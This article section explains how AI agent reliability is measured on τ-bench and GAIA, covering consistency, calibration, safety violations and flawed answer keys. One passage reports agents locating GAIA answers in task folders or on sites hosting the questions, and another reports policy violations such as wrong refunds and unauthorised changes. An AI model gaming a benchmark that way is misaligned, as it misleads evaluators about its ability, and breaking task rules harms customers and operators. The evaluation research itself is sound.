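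A model's reliability also depended on the task. In Princeton HAL's *Agent* profile, GPT-5.5 has a reliability of 0.89 on τ-bench but 0.79 on GAIA, mainly because it was less consistent on GAIA (0.61, compared with 0.84 on τ-bench).

More accurate agents are usually more reliable by this measure, even though reliability has risen slowly. Across the dashboard's 15 agents, the correlation between accuracy and reliability is 0.92, or 0.76 on GAIA alone, as calculated here from the published figures. But the reliability scores fall in a narrow range. The least accurate agent solves 16.7 per cent of tasks and has a reliability of 0.69, while the most accurate solves 80.0 per cent and has 0.85. Some of that narrowness comes from the formulas, since even a poor agent can score above 0.9 on robustness. Comparing the slopes of the two trends therefore exaggerates how far reliability lags behind accuracy.

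The correlation between accuracy and reliability has exceptions. On GAIA, two agents with accuracies of 25.7 and 76.2 per cent both scored 0.82 for reliability, because the less accurate agent was more consistent while the other was more predictable. This can happen because the reliability score deliberately leaves out accuracy, so a buyer needs to look at both numbers.

As of late November 2026, the dashboard still covered only 15 agents and listed Claude Opus 4.8 as untested. The newest model in the paper dates from May 2026, so the finding of slow progress doesn't cover later models. The same group has paused adding models to its main agent accuracy leaderboard to concentrate on reliability, according to Princeton HAL's *TAU-bench Airline*.

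### Better calibration, uneven discrimination

Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model consistently underconfident on GAIA, while every agent was overconfident on τ-bench. The next table gives the ECE of the same three models on τ-bench and the ECE each would have if it always reported 100% confidence, which equals its error rate.

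| Model | ECE (%) | ECE if always certain (%) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 67.1 | 79.5 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.2 | 39.7 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.0 | 20.5 | 0.72 |

From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, the ECE fell by 16 percentage points and the error rate fell by 19. An agent that always claims certainty has an ECE equal to its error rate, so the same gain in accuracy would have lowered its ECE by 19 points. Higher accuracy could therefore account for the whole drop in ECE, as it could for part of the improvement on Humanity's Last Exam.

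Discrimination is better evidence that an agent can recognise its own failures, because higher accuracy alone doesn't raise the AUROC. It generally improved on τ-bench, where older models scored close to chance. But the rise from 0.57 to 0.72 is based on 78 attempts per model, and GPT-5.5 failed only 16 of them, so some of the rise may be random variation. Rabanser and colleagues also found that setting aside low-confidence answers barely improved accuracy on τ-bench for most models, with a modest benefit only for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7.

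On GAIA, discrimination did not improve noticeably and got worse in some recent models. The most accurate agent (79.2 per cent) has the lowest AUROC (0.57), while the least accurate (12.9 per cent) has an AUROC of 0.73. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that failure is easier to notice on τ-bench because the simulated customer responds to what the agent does, whereas a web search gives no such feedback.

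### Safety as a separate constraint

Rabanser and colleagues use "safety" in a narrow sense, for how often an agent breaks the rules of its task and how much harm this could do. On τ-bench, the rules concern unauthorised changes, wrong amounts of money, identity checks and customers who try to talk the agent out of company policy. GPT-4o reads the record of each task and looks for violations. The worst one in a task has a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, and the two safety metrics combine as

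safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

GPT-5.5 broke a rule in 6.4 per cent of attempts, with an average severity of 0.60, so its safety score is 1 − 0.064 × 0.60, or 0.96. Claude 3 Haiku broke a rule in 64 per cent of attempts. Recent models committed far fewer violations, and most were not severe. The most common violations were wrong charges and refunds.

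The overall score excludes safety because an average would hide rare disasters. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that behaves safely 99 per cent of the time and causes catastrophic harm in the remaining 1 per cent. They recommend treating safety as a hard constraint, which an agent must meet however well it performs otherwise. An airline might refuse to use any agent that had exposed a passenger's data, even if its reliability score was 0.95.

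However, the safety score is an average. The agent in the paper's example would score 0.99, and so would an agent that committed a minor violation, with a severity of 0.25, in 4 per cent of tasks. The airline needs the harm metric to tell them apart, which is 0 for the first agent and 0.75 for the second. The paper doesn't set a minimum for any of these numbers.

The severity scale is also lenient. GPT-4o first rates each error from 0 to 10, and its instructions list the exposure of personal data under "high", between 6 and 8. The conversion then counts any rating above 5.5 and up to 8 as medium, with a severity of 0.5.

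### Flawed answer keys and leaked answers

Wrong answer keys made agents look overconfident on τ-bench, as on Humanity's Last Exam. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for the 26 verified tasks describes the errors in the excluded tasks. Some answer keys required the agent to cancel flights against the airline's policy. Others contained wrong passenger details, and some requests were ambiguous or concerned dates that had already passed.

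The effect was large. Princeton HAL has two entries for GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting, *GPT-5.2 (xhigh)*, that can be compared: one covers all 50 tasks and the other covers the 26 verified ones.

| Tasks | Accuracy (%) | ECE (%) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 | 51.6 | 32.4 | 0.62 |
| 26 verified | 67.7 | 19.0 | 0.75 |

Removing the flawed tasks cut the ECE by more than 13 points without any change to the model. The calibration metric for the 13 agents in an earlier version of the dashboard ranged from 0.29 to 0.74 across all 50 tasks on Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page, and from 0.39 to 0.93 across the verified tasks. Some of the excluded tasks may also have been harder, so incorrect grading may not explain the entire difference. Consistency and robustness did not improve as reliably, probably because an agent can fail the same faulty task every time.

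Agents could find the correct answers to GAIA's tasks. The folder that held each task's files also contained the answer, and some file paths revealed the benchmark's name. Agents often went straight to a website that hosted a copy of the questions and answers. Rabanser and colleagues removed the answers from the files, hid the benchmark's name and blocked common sites that host GAIA. They also fixed faults that had put agents at a disadvantage, such as a missing software component that made every task with an Excel spreadsheet fail.

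### Objections and admitted limits

A separate reliability score is useful because two agents with the same accuracy can differ in whether they always fail the same tasks or fail different ones each time. Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent that never failed would also be perfectly consistent and could safely claim certainty, but they point out that current agents are far from perfect accuracy. In their post, they estimate that accuracy would have to reach 99.9 to 99.999 per cent before reliability stopped mattering for unsupervised, high-stakes work.

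Another objection is that reliability isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would be consistent but not very useful. Rabanser and colleagues reply that users can change the weights or leave out metrics that don't suit their purpose. That makes the score more useful to each user, but two organisations with different weights can no longer compare their scores.

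They also concede that reliability may be improving fast enough, even if accuracy is improving faster. If the linear trend in their earlier data continued, agents would reach 100 per cent reliability in about three years. They doubt the trend will stay linear, because they expect the step from 90 to 99 per cent to be about as hard as the step from 99 to 99.9. They chose their metrics before running the experiments so that the results could not influence the choice, but acknowledge that the choice is still partly subjective.

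The evidence covers only two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each. A scaffold is the software that connects a model to its tools, and a different one could change the results. Where possible, the researchers set the temperature (the same quantity T that recalibrates a classifier) to zero, so that the model always chose its most probable next token. In practice, a higher temperature may improve accuracy but increase variation, so the tests may overestimate how consistent a working agent would be. Finally, the safety results depend on GPT-4o's judgements, which can be wrong.

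### Recoverability and governability

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, keep the four dimensions and add two for systems that act or remember. Recoverability is whether people can detect, stop and reverse a failure, including the average time they need to notice and repair one. If the airline's agent cancels the wrong flight, recoverability depends on how quickly staff find out and whether they can restore the seat. Governability is whether people can audit and restrict the agent's decisions over time, and whether they can delete stored data when required.

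Pan and colleagues would also count some correct answers as failures. If an agent reaches the right refund by inventing a rule, its reasoning has failed, even though τ-bench would record a success. They count it as reliable behaviour when an agent notices a gap in its reasoning and passes the case to a person. Scoring agents this way requires checking the individual steps, but they warn that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

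They also want anyone who claims a system is reliable to state what counts as a failure and under which conditions the claim holds. Changing the model, its instructions or its tools requires repeating the affected tests. Their proposal is mainly a framework, with questions to ask for each dimension. The three case studies concern self-driving cars, a classifier and a simulation of errors in perception systems, so they don't measure recoverability or governability in language-model agents.
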